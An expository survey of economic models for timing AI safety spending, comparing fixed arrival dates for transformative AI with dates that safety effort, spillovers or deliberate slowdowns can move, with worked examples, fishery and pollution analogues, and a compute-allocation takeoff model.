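# AI arrival dates that depend on safety effort: models and results

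## Scheduling safety work against a fixed arrival date

AI safety research aims to lower the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. Much of this work has to be done before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with such large effects on the world that the work would come too late afterwards. Nobody knows when that will be. Over the past decade or so, philosophers, economists and advisers to philanthropists have modeled how to spread the work over the remaining years.

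Most of the early models assume that safety work does not affect the arrival date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) criticizes most previous research for trying to predict the date "as if it were a fixed and inevitable moment". A date is fixed in this sense if no choice in the model changes the probabilities of when AI arrives, though the date can still be very uncertain. If some choice does change those probabilities, the date is endogenous.

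### Dates, rates and returns

An arrival distribution assigns a probability to each date at which transformative AI might arrive. The distributions people hold are wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he kept the median and would not rule out arrival within nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost everything. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he sees a more than 10 percent chance that such AI will arrive after 2050.

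The arrival rate is a different quantity: the chance that AI arrives now, given that it hasn't yet. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term and gets 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. Someone who reaches the second term without transformative AI should therefore expect it during that term with probability 35/72, or about 49 percent. For the third term the figure is 13/37, about 35 percent. So the rate rises and then falls, although the forecaster has never changed his mind. In symbols, if p(t) is the probability density of arrival at date t and S(t) is the probability that AI has not arrived by then, the arrival rate is

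λ(t) = p(t) / S(t).

Conversely, S(t) equals e raised to minus the integral of the arrival rate up to time t. Other models with random end dates use the same definition, including the one in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Pollution Control with Asymmetric Time Horizons*.

Safety research builds up safety knowledge, which modellers measure by how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Returns diminish in two ways. Doubling the spending in a given year does not double that year's progress, because good researchers are scarce and some steps have to wait for others. Additional knowledge also tends to help less when there is already a lot of it. The budget is limited, so money spent this year is not available next year.

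### The standard problem

Let x(t) be the effort at date t, and let g(x) be the knowledge that this effort adds, with g flattening out as x grows. R(t) is the knowledge accumulated so far and Q(R) the chance that things go well if AI arrives when knowledge stands at R. The planner picks a schedule of effort, within the budget, to make the following as large as possible:

U = ∫₀^∞ p(t) · Q(R(t)) dt.

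This is the chance of a good outcome at each possible arrival date, averaged over the dates.

Now add one unit of effort at date s. Knowledge goes up by g′(x(s)) and stays up. If AI arrives at some later date t, the chance of a good outcome is higher by Q′(R(t)) times that amount. If AI arrived before s, the extra unit does nothing. The value of the unit is the sum over all later dates, weighted by probability, and on the best schedule it is the same number μ at every date when any work happens:

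g′(x(s)) · ∫ₛ^∞ p(t) · Q′(R(t)) dt = μ.

In the fixed-arrival problem, the first-order condition requires the left side to be the same in every year. If it were higher in one year than in another, the planner could do better by moving a unit of effort to the year where it is higher.

Savings can also earn a return before they are spent. If they grow at rate r, a unit saved until date s becomes e^(rs) units, so the left side of the condition is multiplied by e^(rs). Suppose the chance of success rises linearly with knowledge, and a year's progress is x^η with η below 1. The condition then implies that the best level of effort grows each year by (r − λ)/(1 − η), so effort should rise over time if savings grow faster than the arrival rate λ and fall if they grow more slowly. With η at 0.3 and savings growing at 8.5 percent a year, spending should rise by 5 percent a year if the arrival rate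 is 5 percent a year, and fall by 5 percent a year if the arrival rate is 12 percent.

The arrival rate acts as a discount rate here, as it does quite generally. Andrews and Vladimirsky (2013), in *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes*, show that a problem that ends at a random time, with constant rate λ, is equivalent to one that never ends and discounts the future at rate λ. They describe the equivalence as already well known in control theory.

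### Three possible dates

Suppose AI arrives in year 5, year 10 or year 20, each with probability one third. Work done before year 5 helps in all three cases, work in years 5 to 10 helps in two, and later work helps only if AI arrives in year 20. If success rises linearly with knowledge, work in the three periods has weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

If the planner has 100 units of money and a year's progress is the square root of that year's spending, the first-order condition makes each year's spending proportional to the square of that year's weight.

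| When the work happens | Weight | Best spending per year if savings do not grow | Best spending per year if savings grow 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 5 | 1 | 12 | 8.9, rising to 14.6 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 2/3 | 5.3 | 6.5, rising to 10.7 |
| Years 10 to 20 | 1/3 | 1.3 | 2.7, rising to 7.3 |

If the capital doesn't grow, the planner spends 60 of the 100 units in the first five years, and expected knowledge at arrival is about 11 percent higher than if the planner had spent 5 units every year. With 5 percent growth, compounded continuously, the planner allocates about half of the starting capital to those years. Spending in this case rises as each possible date approaches and drops once the date has passed without AI.

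Holding a unit back altogether is justified only if savings grow fast enough to offset the weight it loses by waiting. Leaving aside the diminishing returns within a year, money held until just after year 5 loses a third of its weight, so it must grow by half, which takes 8.4 percent a year. Money held until just after year 10 must triple, which takes 11.6 percent a year. These returns are high for a stock portfolio but unremarkable for a young movement that is recruiting quickly, and much of the argument about timing has been over which comparison applies.

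### Earlier or later

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) sets out the main considerations without equations. He bases the case for waiting on nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety early may find that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

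But Ord also described several kinds of work that are better done early. Changing course is more useful the sooner it happens. So is self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation less likely to collapse, because there is more time to use the results. Growth can multiply labour, and Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building might yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last case because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most.

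He advised spending the early years on growth and course setting and leaving most direct research on specific risks for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the field enough academic standing to grow.

That advice assumed that decades remained. Ord was working from a survey of 174 experts with a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI (2050 among the leading researchers), which left 25 to 35 years. His own median of 2038 now leaves twelve. Slow projects can still keep most of their expected value, though. In the Forethought essay, he considers a book that needs five years to have any effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. In the notation above, a project that begins at s and takes five years to have an effect has weight S(s + 5) instead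 of S(s). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the same uncertainty but covers only "anytime" measures that developers can build into current systems, leaving slower foundational work out of scope. Both choices are compatible with the first-order condition, since a delay reduces a project's weight, and whether the slow project is still worth choosing depends on how much better it is.

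In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord with a reason to do direct work earlier. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so the value of an extra unit of effort is roughly inversely proportional to that total. If AI comes soon, the total will be small, so each unit will be worth more.

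With the same three dates and one unit of work every year, total effort at arrival is 5, 10 or 20 units, and the marginal unit is worth 1/5, 1/10 or 1/20. Early work counts toward all three dates, middle work toward the last two, and late work only toward the last. Summing over those dates puts the values of early, middle and late work in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1, compared with 3 to 2 to 1 in the straight-line case. The growth needed to justify holding money past year 5 rises from 8.4 to 18.5 percent a year.

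Cotton-Barratt put rough numbers on this by asking colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to compare AI within 20 years with AI 20 to 70 years away. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, present work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would get ten times the total resources. Multiplying these ratios makes an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival about three times as valuable as one aimed at later arrival. In a second model, where work today leads to proportionally more work later, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual guesses varied so much (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of resources) that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the answer. He concluded that work on neither problem is orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, which seems to be about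 as much as such inputs can support.

The answer still depends on growth rates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, the source of much early safety funding, at 10 to 25 percent a year. That range includes the 18.5 percent threshold. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, the note concludes that people who can do direct work today have the most leverage if full automation of AI research is only a few years away, while funders have more if it is closer to ten, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly.

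### A spending model with numbers

The most detailed fixed-date model is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which serves as the arrival event. A single funder controls all the money for AI risk and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence combine into "preparedness", and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness at the moment AGI arrives. (The formula in their technical description lacks an exponent of −1, which their simplified version has.) With the optional features off, the model becomes the standard problem above:

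Ṁ = rM − x,  Ṙ = x^η,  U = ∫₀^∞ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt,

where M is money, a dot means change per year, l sets how steep the S-curve is and R₀ marks its middle.

To solve the problem, Cook and Corlouer attach a shadow price to each stock, which is the amount that one more unit of money, research or influence would add to the final chance of success. On the best path, a dollar saved is worth as much as a dollar spent, so the shadow price of money equals the shadow price of research times the research that one more dollar buys. The shadow price of research is the integral in the first-order condition, adjusted for discounting and for research going stale.

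The full model has around 40 inputs. The user gives two points on an arrival distribution, and the program fits a log-normal curve through them. By default, starting capital is $4 billion and grows at 20 percent a year, with the growth rate falling towards 8.5 percent. Doubling research spending multiplies that year's progress by only 1.23, and for influence the factor is 1.15. Influence has a half-life of under three years and gets steadily more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook wrote that he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, and for only five minutes in some cases.

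The next table gives the approximate best yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. The brackets show the gain in the objective over spending a constant 4 percent.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5% (+2%) |

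The paper therefore recommends that funders spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. It estimates that the community was spending at most 3 percent. In the bottom right corner, where the problem is hard and AGI is far off, getting the schedule right barely matters because the funder stays on the flat lower part of the S-curve whatever it does.

The model can also include an alarm, a period just before arrival in which the funder knows the date and can quickly spend some of its remaining money. A six-month alarm with 10 percent of the money available raises the objective by 36 percent, and a year with 20 percent raises it by 56 percent. Cook and Corlouer found that an alarm raised earlier spending, though one might expect it to be a reason to hold money back. This is hard to reconcile with Cook's guess, in a later exercise that drew nearly all the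 inputs at random, that leaving the alarm out would also raise spending. That exercise had few samples, and its best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, well below the headline 35 percent.

The starting capital is out of date. It rests on an estimate of $32.3 billion for the whole community, $17 billion of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt within weeks of publication. Halving the capital lowers the model's objective from 0.32 to 0.22. A poorer funder should also save more at first, until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

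*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an earlier, simpler model and gives lower spending rates. The arrival date is again fixed and log-normal, but the funder also values money left over after a safe arrival. Spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year for a median around 2050, and at only 5 percent for a median ten years away. An earlier draft of the same model put no value on leftover money, and its best schedule spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. So a good part of the gap between the low and high recommendations may come from how much the funder values money after a safe arrival, which has little to do with safety research.

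### What a fixed date leaves out

Cook and Corlouer list as a limitation their assumption that "AGI timelines are independent of our spending schedule". They suggest letting the arrival distribution depend on the funder's influence, so that influence could push the date back. They doubt that this would change much for near dates and are less sure about distant ones. They also note that heavy spending on AI risk might bring the date forward by drawing attention to AI and speeding up investment in it.

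Safety effort can affect the arrival date in three main ways, and the economist Li Gan's work touches on all of them. The first is spillover, since some safety research also makes AI more capable and so brings arrival closer. The second is deliberate slowing. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a developer can take the computing power for extra safety work from its customers, which doesn't change the dates of new capabilities, or from capability research, which delays them. The third is the response of rivals, who may race harder or ease off. Gan represents rivals in that model only by a deadline, a cap on how late any capability may arrive, and treats competing labs in a companion paper.

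*An Optimal Control Problem With a Random Stopping Time*, from the 1980s, already covers the mathematics of processes whose chance of ending depends on their state and on the controller's choices. Because of this dependence, the first-order condition in the safety problem has an extra term for the effect of a unit of effort on the arrival date.

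## What changes when effort moves the arrival date

Suppose that effort x adds g(x) to safety knowledge R, as before, and also changes the arrival rate, which becomes λ(t, x). Effort lowers the planner's payoff by c(x), measured in the same units as the chance of success. If AI arrives, the planner still gets Q(R), the chance of a good outcome. If AI has not arrived by date t, the planner's position is worth V(t, R), the best expected payoff from then on after subtracting c(x) for later effort.

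During a short interval dt, the planner pays c(x)dt. AI arrives with probability λ(t, x)dt, and otherwise the planner carries on with slightly more knowledge. So

V(t, R) = max over x of { −c(x)dt + λ(t, x)dt · Q(R) + [1 − λ(t, x)dt] · V(t + dt, R + g(x)dt) }.

Expand the last term, cancel V(t, R) on both sides and divide by dt:

0 = V_t + max over x of { V_R · g(x) + λ(t, x) · (Q − V) − c(x) }.

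Subscripts mark partial derivatives, so V_R is the value of one more unit of knowledge, and λ_x is the amount by which one more unit of effort raises the arrival rate. At the best level of effort, a little more of it leaves the expression in braces unchanged:

V_R · g′(x) + λ_x · (Q − V) = c′(x).

The first term is what the extra knowledge is worth. The second is the change in the arrival rate, multiplied by what the planner gains or loses if AI arrives now. When effort has no effect on the date, λ_x is zero, the second term vanishes, and the first-order condition of the standard problem remains. (V_R is then the same sum over later arrival dates as before, worked out from date t by a planner who knows that AI hasn't arrived yet.)

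Economists have long used this kind of derivation to study natural resources. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, apply it to a fishery that may collapse, and their equation has the same middle term. The chance of collapse in their model depends on the stock of fish, so this year's catch affects it only by changing the stock. Safety work can affect AI by either route. A large experiment may help capability researchers only while it runs, whereas a published method may help them for years. With the published method, the arrival rate depends on R, and the effect shows up inside the value of knowledge:

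V_R = ∫ₜ^∞ [S(s)/S(t)] · [λ · Q′(R) + λ_R · (Q − V)] ds.

Here S(s)/S(t) is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by date s, given that it hadn't arrived by date t. The method affects the arrival rate every year until AI arrives, so the planner has to count the effect in each of those years.

### The value of waiting

The difference V − Q is the value of waiting: the value of the position in which AI has not arrived, minus the value if it arrived now. Moving it to the right-hand side shows what it means for a project with spillovers:

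V_R · g′(x) = c′(x) + λ_x · (V − Q).

A safety project that brings AI closer has to justify both its ordinary costs and the added risk from earlier arrival. Suppose the probability that things go well is 50 percent if AI arrives today and 75 percent if it arrives at its usual random date, a difference of 25 percentage points. A project that raises the arrival rate by one percentage point for a year adds a one percent chance of losing those 25 points, which lowers the chance of success by a quarter of a point. The project is worth doing if the knowledge it produces raises the chance of success by more than that, after accounting for its other costs.

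A deliberate slowdown works through the same term with the sign reversed. Let z be the amount of restraint, such as leaving chips idle or testing each model for longer, and let k(z) be its cost. Restraint lowers the arrival rate, so λ_z is negative, and the best amount satisfies

−λ_z · (V − Q) = k′(z).

Lowering the arrival rate by one percentage point for a year is worth a quarter of a point in the chance of success, the same amount lost to the spillover. Anyone who thinks a slowdown would justify a large sacrifice should therefore also count the spillovers of safety research as a large loss. But a planner who can slow AI with little sacrifice needn't worry much about spillovers. If a project adds one point to the arrival rate, and restraint can remove that point by giving up a tenth of a point in the chance of success, then the loss from the spillover is at most a tenth of a point, however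 valuable waiting is.

V − Q can also be negative. The waiting position includes everything that may happen in the meantime, including further safety research, other disasters and years without the benefits of AI. If immediate arrival would be better than waiting, V − Q is negative, so spillovers count in a project's favour and slowing does harm. The same equations cover both cases. In *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2012) make this point about environmental policy, where the event may be a catastrophe or a welcome technological breakthrough.

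The value of extra time also depends on how people use it. V is calculated assuming that the planner makes the best use of every later year, so a planner who expects less should value waiting less. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) argues that extra time has value only if safety research turns it into protection.

### An example with constant rates

The example below is an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything.

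AI arrives at a constant rate λ, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate a, so that R = at. If AI arrives at date t, the risk of catastrophe is p·e^(−at). It starts at p and shrinks as knowledge grows. Averaging over arrival dates gives the expected risk:

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) · p·e^(−at) dt = pλ/(λ + a).

Let p be 0.5 and both rates be 0.1 a year. The expected wait is ten years, the risk on arrival halves about every seven years, and the expected risk is 25 percent. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the risk would be 18 percent. The expected risk is higher because AI arrives within the first five years in 39 percent of cases, before much learning has happened.

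Now suppose that extra safety work raises the learning rate by half, to 0.15. The benefit depends on what happens to the arrival rate.

| Learning rate | Arrival rate | Expected wait | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 years | 25% |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 10 years | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 8.3 years | 22.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 5.6 years | 27.3% |

With a fixed arrival date, the work removes five points of risk. If it also raises the arrival rate by 20 percent, to 0.12, it removes only 2.8 points, so more than two fifths of the benefit is lost. At 0.15 the work has no effect on risk, and above that it increases risk overall.

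The expected risk can also be written as p/(1 + a/λ), so it depends on the two rates only through their ratio. Safety work lowers the risk if it speeds up learning by a larger percentage than it speeds up the arrival of AI, and breaks even if the two percentages are equal.

Under this rule, a project's break-even point depends on how fast the field already learns. Suppose a project adds 0.01 to the learning rate. If the field already learns at 0.1 a year, that is a 10 percent improvement, and the project breaks even if it raises the arrival rate from 0.10 to 0.11. If the field learns at only 0.02 a year, the same project improves learning by 50 percent and breaks even if it raises the arrival rate from 0.10 to 0.15. So the less safety research is already under way, the more spillover a given addition can have without doing harm.

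The value of waiting in this example is

V − Q = p·e^(−R) · a/(λ + a).

With the first set of numbers, the chance of success is 50 percent if AI arrives at the start and 75 percent if it arrives at its random date, so immediate arrival lowers it by the 25 points calculated above. If ten years pass without AI, the loss from immediate arrival falls to 9 points, since most of the risk that learning could remove has already gone. The same spillover then reduces the chance of success by about a third as much as it did at the start, so the timing of such work matters.

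The constant learning rate is the least realistic part of the example. Suppose instead that learning continues at a rate of 0.1 for ten years and then stops because the remaining problems are too hard. Expected risk rises from 25 to 28 percent. After year ten, the risk on arrival stays at 18 percent, which is still large, but waiting longer has no value because an arrival thirty years later would be just as dangerous. The case for slowing AI therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling, and a high risk alone isn't enough.

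### Slowing AI and learning faster

How much is a permanent slowdown worth? Differentiating the expected risk with respect to the arrival rate gives the reduction in risk for each unit taken off that rate:

pa/(λ + a)².

The general condition leads to the same formula. A permanent slowdown gains the value of waiting at every date until AI arrives. At date t that value is p·e^(−at) · a/(λ + a), and the probability that AI has not arrived by then is e^(−λt). Integrating the product over all dates gives pa/(λ + a)².

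The next table varies the learning rate, with the arrival rate fixed at 0.1 and p at 0.5. The last column shows how many points of risk a small slowdown removes for each percentage point it takes off the arrival rate.

| Learning rate | Expected risk | Value of slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 41.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 1.11 |
| 0.50 | 8.3% | 0.69 |

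Without learning, slowing is worthless because it only delays the same risk. Slowing is most valuable when learning proceeds at the same rate as arrival. When learning is faster than that, it removes so much of the danger by itself that extra time adds less and less.

Slowing and safety work are therefore complements when a is below λ. Faster learning makes a slowdown more valuable, and a slowdown makes faster learning more valuable by giving it more time to accumulate. When a exceeds λ they become substitutes, and more of one reduces the value of the other. The change comes when the risk on arrival halves in about 70 percent of the expected wait, which is seven years if the expected wait is ten. With that ten-year wait, someone who believes that safety research needs fifteen years to halve the risk should expect slowing and safety work to make each other more valuable, while someone who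 believes that it needs three should expect each to make the other less valuable.

The result depends on measuring the benefit in percentage points. Per unit, a small slowdown removes a share a/(λ(λ + a)) of the remaining risk, and this share keeps rising with the learning rate. A planner who values halving a small risk as much as halving a large one would never see slowdown and faster learning as substitutes. For most decisions, percentage points seem the better measure because they track the expected loss.

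For larger changes, halving the arrival rate has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, because both halve the ratio of the arrival rate to the learning rate. Either change lowers the risk from 25 to 16.7 percent in the first example. The better choice depends on what each costs. Doubling the learning rate may take far more than twice the spending, because returns diminish quickly in Cook and Corlouer's model.

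### What environmental economists found

*Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) is an early model of a date that depends on the planner's choices. A society lives off a mineral without knowing how much of it there is, and when the mineral runs out, consumption drops to zero for good. Let C be consumption per year, W(C) the welfare it provides, and γ the chance, per unit extracted, that the mineral runs out, given that it hasn't so far. The chance of running out within a short time is then γC multiplied by that time, so consumption moves the date directly, as safety work with spillovers does.

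With a discount rate ρ, and with ε measuring how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, consumption on the best path grows each year by

[γ · (W/W′ − C) − ρ] / ε.

If society knew the size of the reserves, only −ρ/ε would be left, and consumption would fall from the start. The term with γ is always positive, so consumption falls more slowly than it would with known reserves, and it may even rise. Cropper interprets this term as a conservation motive, because using less now makes it less likely that the mineral runs out now.

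But a motive for caution doesn't always make the mineral last longer. In one of Cropper's cases, γ stays the same however much society has extracted. Planned consumption is then constant, so any finite amount of the mineral runs out sooner than it would if society knew the amount and spread it over an endless future.

When the planner can't influence the danger, it usually encourages haste. Polasky and his coauthors show this with their fishery. Without any danger of collapse, the manager keeps the stock at the level where one more fish in the water adds to growth at exactly the discount rate ρ. Now let the whole stock collapse at a constant rate h. Polasky and colleagues find that the condition becomes

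G′(s) = ρ + h,

where G(s) is the yearly growth of a stock of size s. The danger acts exactly like extra discounting, and the manager catches more fish while there are any. With the growth curve from their illustration, G(s) = s(1 − s), and with ρ and h both at 5 percent, the best stock falls from 47.5 to 45 percent of the maximum.

If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, h depends on s and the condition gains another term:

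G′(s) = ρ + h(s) + h′(s) · G(s)/(ρ + h(s)).

The derivative h′ is negative, so the last term favors a larger stock. This term reflects the value of waiting, since a collapse would destroy the whole future value of the fishery. The net effect on the stock can be positive or negative, which is why Polasky and his coauthors call this case ambiguous. With the numbers above, though, even a small influence of the stock on the chance of collapse is enough to justify keeping more fish than if collapse were impossible. The two effects cancel if raising the stock by a tenth of its maximum would lower the yearly chance of collapse from 5 to 4.8 percent, and any stronger influence favors a larger stock.

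A fixed danger doesn't always lead to faster harvesting, however. Suppose the fish survive the event but reproduce more slowly afterwards. A constant chance of such a shift doesn't change the best stock beforehand, because the manager can still sell a fish left in the water for the same price after the shift. If the manager can influence the chance, only the motive for caution remains, so the best stock is larger.

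The same distinction applies to safety work. In Cook and Corlouer's model, unspent money loses its use when AI arrives, which gives the funder a reason not to save for too long. Safety knowledge is still useful then, and that is when its benefit comes. Treating a fixed arrival rate as extra discounting therefore suits money better than knowledge.

*Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) applies similar reasoning to an avoidable risk of irreversible catastrophe that either stays constant or grows as pollution builds up. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, by de Zeeuw and Zemel, summarizes this work and several related papers on catastrophes that destroy all value. In these models, a constant risk leads to more emissions, while a risk that grows with pollution has an ambiguous effect.

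In their own model, the event is milder. Society carries on, but each unit of pollution does more damage afterward. The danger of this event always leads to lower emissions. If the chance of the event depends strongly enough on pollution, the best level of emissions is even lower before the event than after it. *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe* (Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk, 1998), which builds on Clarke and Reed's method and uses a numerical climate model, similarly supports lower emissions. It concludes that a possible catastrophe would be a major reason to cut emissions even if gradual warming did no damage.

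De Zeeuw and Zemel also let society prepare for the event, for instance by building dikes, much as safety knowledge makes the arrival of AI less dangerous. The option to prepare raises optimal emissions even before anyone has built anything, because the event will do less harm. In the example with constant rates, existing knowledge similarly lowers the value of waiting through the factor e^(−R). But faster learning can raise that value, because the planner can use the extra time to prepare further. I would therefore be careful about reading the dike result as evidence that safety work always weakens the case for slowing AI.

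The danger can also come from crossing an unknown threshold. In *Accounting for global warming risks*, Tsur and Zemel (1996) study a climate catastrophe that strikes once pollution passes such a threshold. Without this risk, the best policy leads to the same pollution level from any starting point. The risk creates a range of levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution steady by emitting only as much as nature removes. If pollution starts outside the range, it should move to the nearest end and stay there. Holding pollution steady is safe in this model because a level that has caused no catastrophe so far won't cause one later, whereas with a random arrival rate the event can happen in any year, even if nothing else changes.

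Some of these models have more than one steady state. In Cropper's model of pollution, a society that starts out fairly clean may do best to stay clean, while a heavily polluted one may find that further cleaning reduces the chance of disaster too little to justify it. Similarly, when safety effort changes the arrival rate, more than one level of effort may satisfy the general condition for safety effort, and the planner has to compare their total values to find the best.

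Whether a date is fixed also depends on who is choosing. Tsur and Zemel's survey describes a growing economy in which greenhouse gases raise the chance of a catastrophe. The best long-run policy allows no man-made emissions beyond the natural rate, because a richer society has more to lose and can more easily afford clean substitutes. The market instead uses as much fossil fuel as is economic, because everyone shares the danger. Each small emitter can treat the chance of catastrophe as fixed, although emitters together determine it.

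AI safety differs from the fishery and pollution models, where restraint can reduce the danger without any research because fish left alone multiply and pollution decays. Gan adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which developers build with the same computing power that advances AI. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of that research provides, so any value for the learning rate a is still a judgment.

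## A model in which research compute sets the date

Gan's 2026 papers put capability and safety knowledge into one model of the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The end of this period counts as the arrival of transformative AI. The arrival date depends on how much computing power (compute) a developer gives to capability research. Gan first sets out the model for a single regulated developer, then uses it to ask who should pay for extra safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the model to competing developers.

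### Compute and capability

Time t is in months from the start of the takeoff period. Installed compute K(t) is set to 1 at the start and doubles every six months, so K(t) = 2^(t/6). The developer gives a share x of this compute to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. At full speed, meaning the usual division of compute and no restraint, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent, and customers 45 percent.

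Capability F is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

Ḟ = φ(F) · √(x · K(t)).

Because of the square root, a developer needs four times the research compute to double the pace. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F. Gan lets it rise tenfold over the period, since better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

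At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Research compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and better AI speeds it up another tenfold, for an overall speedup of 28-fold. Most of the progress therefore comes late. Capability reaches 0.29 after a year and 0.5 after 15.1 months, so the second half of the progress takes less than three months.

### From research share to date

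To find the date for another research share, divide the capability equation by φ(F) and add up both sides over the period:

∫₀¹ dF/φ(F) = ∫₀ᵀ √(x · K(t)) dt.

The left side is a fixed amount of research that any developer must accumulate to finish. The right side is what a developer has accumulated by month T. If x is constant, the right side is proportional to √x · (2^(T/12) − 1), because √K doubles every twelve months. The full-speed developer meets the same requirement with x = 0.5 and T = 18, so

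T(x) = 12 · log₂[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) · √(0.5/x)].

The function φ, which describes feedback from AI to AI research, affects the path of progress between the start and completion. But once the full-speed period is set at 18 months, φ does not affect how much a smaller research share delays completion.

If the developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the square root is 1.41 and the bracket is 3.59, so completion moves from month 18 to month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, and the full-speed period still took 18 months, the work would take 1.41 times as long and the delay would be 7.5 months.

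| Research share | Completion when compute doubles every six months | Completion when compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | month 14.6 | month 13.1 |
| 50% | month 18 | month 18 |
| 25% | month 22.1 | month 25.5 |
| 12.5% | month 26.6 | month 36 |
| 5% | month 33.1 | month 56.9 |
| 1% | month 45.6 | month 127.3 |

Because compute keeps growing, halving the share given to capability research can never delay completion by more than six months, however long the takeoff period is. Suppose a developer does no capability research for six months, then gives it 25 percent of a compute stock that has doubled in the meantime. It now uses as much research compute as the full-speed developer did six months earlier, so it follows the same path six months late. A developer that gives research 25 percent from the beginning also has the results of those first six months, so it must finish sooner.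 By the same reasoning, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

The delay depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled only once a year, halving the share would delay completion by 5.4 months. The effect of changing the share also depends on the developer's starting share. Raising the research share from 5 to 6 percent brings completion forward by 1.3 months, compared with only 0.11 months for raising it from 50 to 51 percent.

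### A known requirement or an unknown one

The date in Gan's model is certain once the developer has chosen its shares. In the general condition for safety effort, by contrast, AI could arrive at any moment, and effort changed the chance that it did. The two forms are closely related. Suppose that nobody knows how much research is required. Let A be the research accumulated so far and b(A) the chance, per unit of further research, that the requirement is met, given that it hasn't been so far. The arrival rate is then

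λ(t) = b(A) · √(x · K(t)).

This has the same structure as Cropper's model of a mineral with unknown reserves. Gan's model corresponds to the case where a society knows exactly how much of the mineral it has.

If b is constant and the average requirement equals Gan's fixed one, then at full speed AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within six months and a 63 percent chance by month 18. Halving the research share lowers these chances to 15 and 51 percent. So a developer that doesn't know the requirement has to plan for AI arriving after only a few months of safety research, an early arrival that cannot happen in Gan's model.

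A temporary cut in research also has different effects in the two forms. If the arrival rate depends only on current effort, a cut lowers that rate only while it lasts. If the date depends on accumulated research, the developer has to make up the lost research. Halving the research share for the first six months delays completion by 0.7 months. The same cut in months 12 to 18 delays it by 1.4 months, because twice as much research is lost.

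### Safety knowledge and catastrophe

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. As before, R is safety knowledge, now measured so that catastrophe hazard is proportional to e^(−R). Knowledge grows at the rate

Ṙ = σ · [½ + ½ · √(s/0.05)],

where σ is the knowledge added per month at the usual safety share of 5 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by about a fifth, and even putting all compute into safety research makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

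Let θ(t) be the catastrophe hazard, the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It is

θ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−R).

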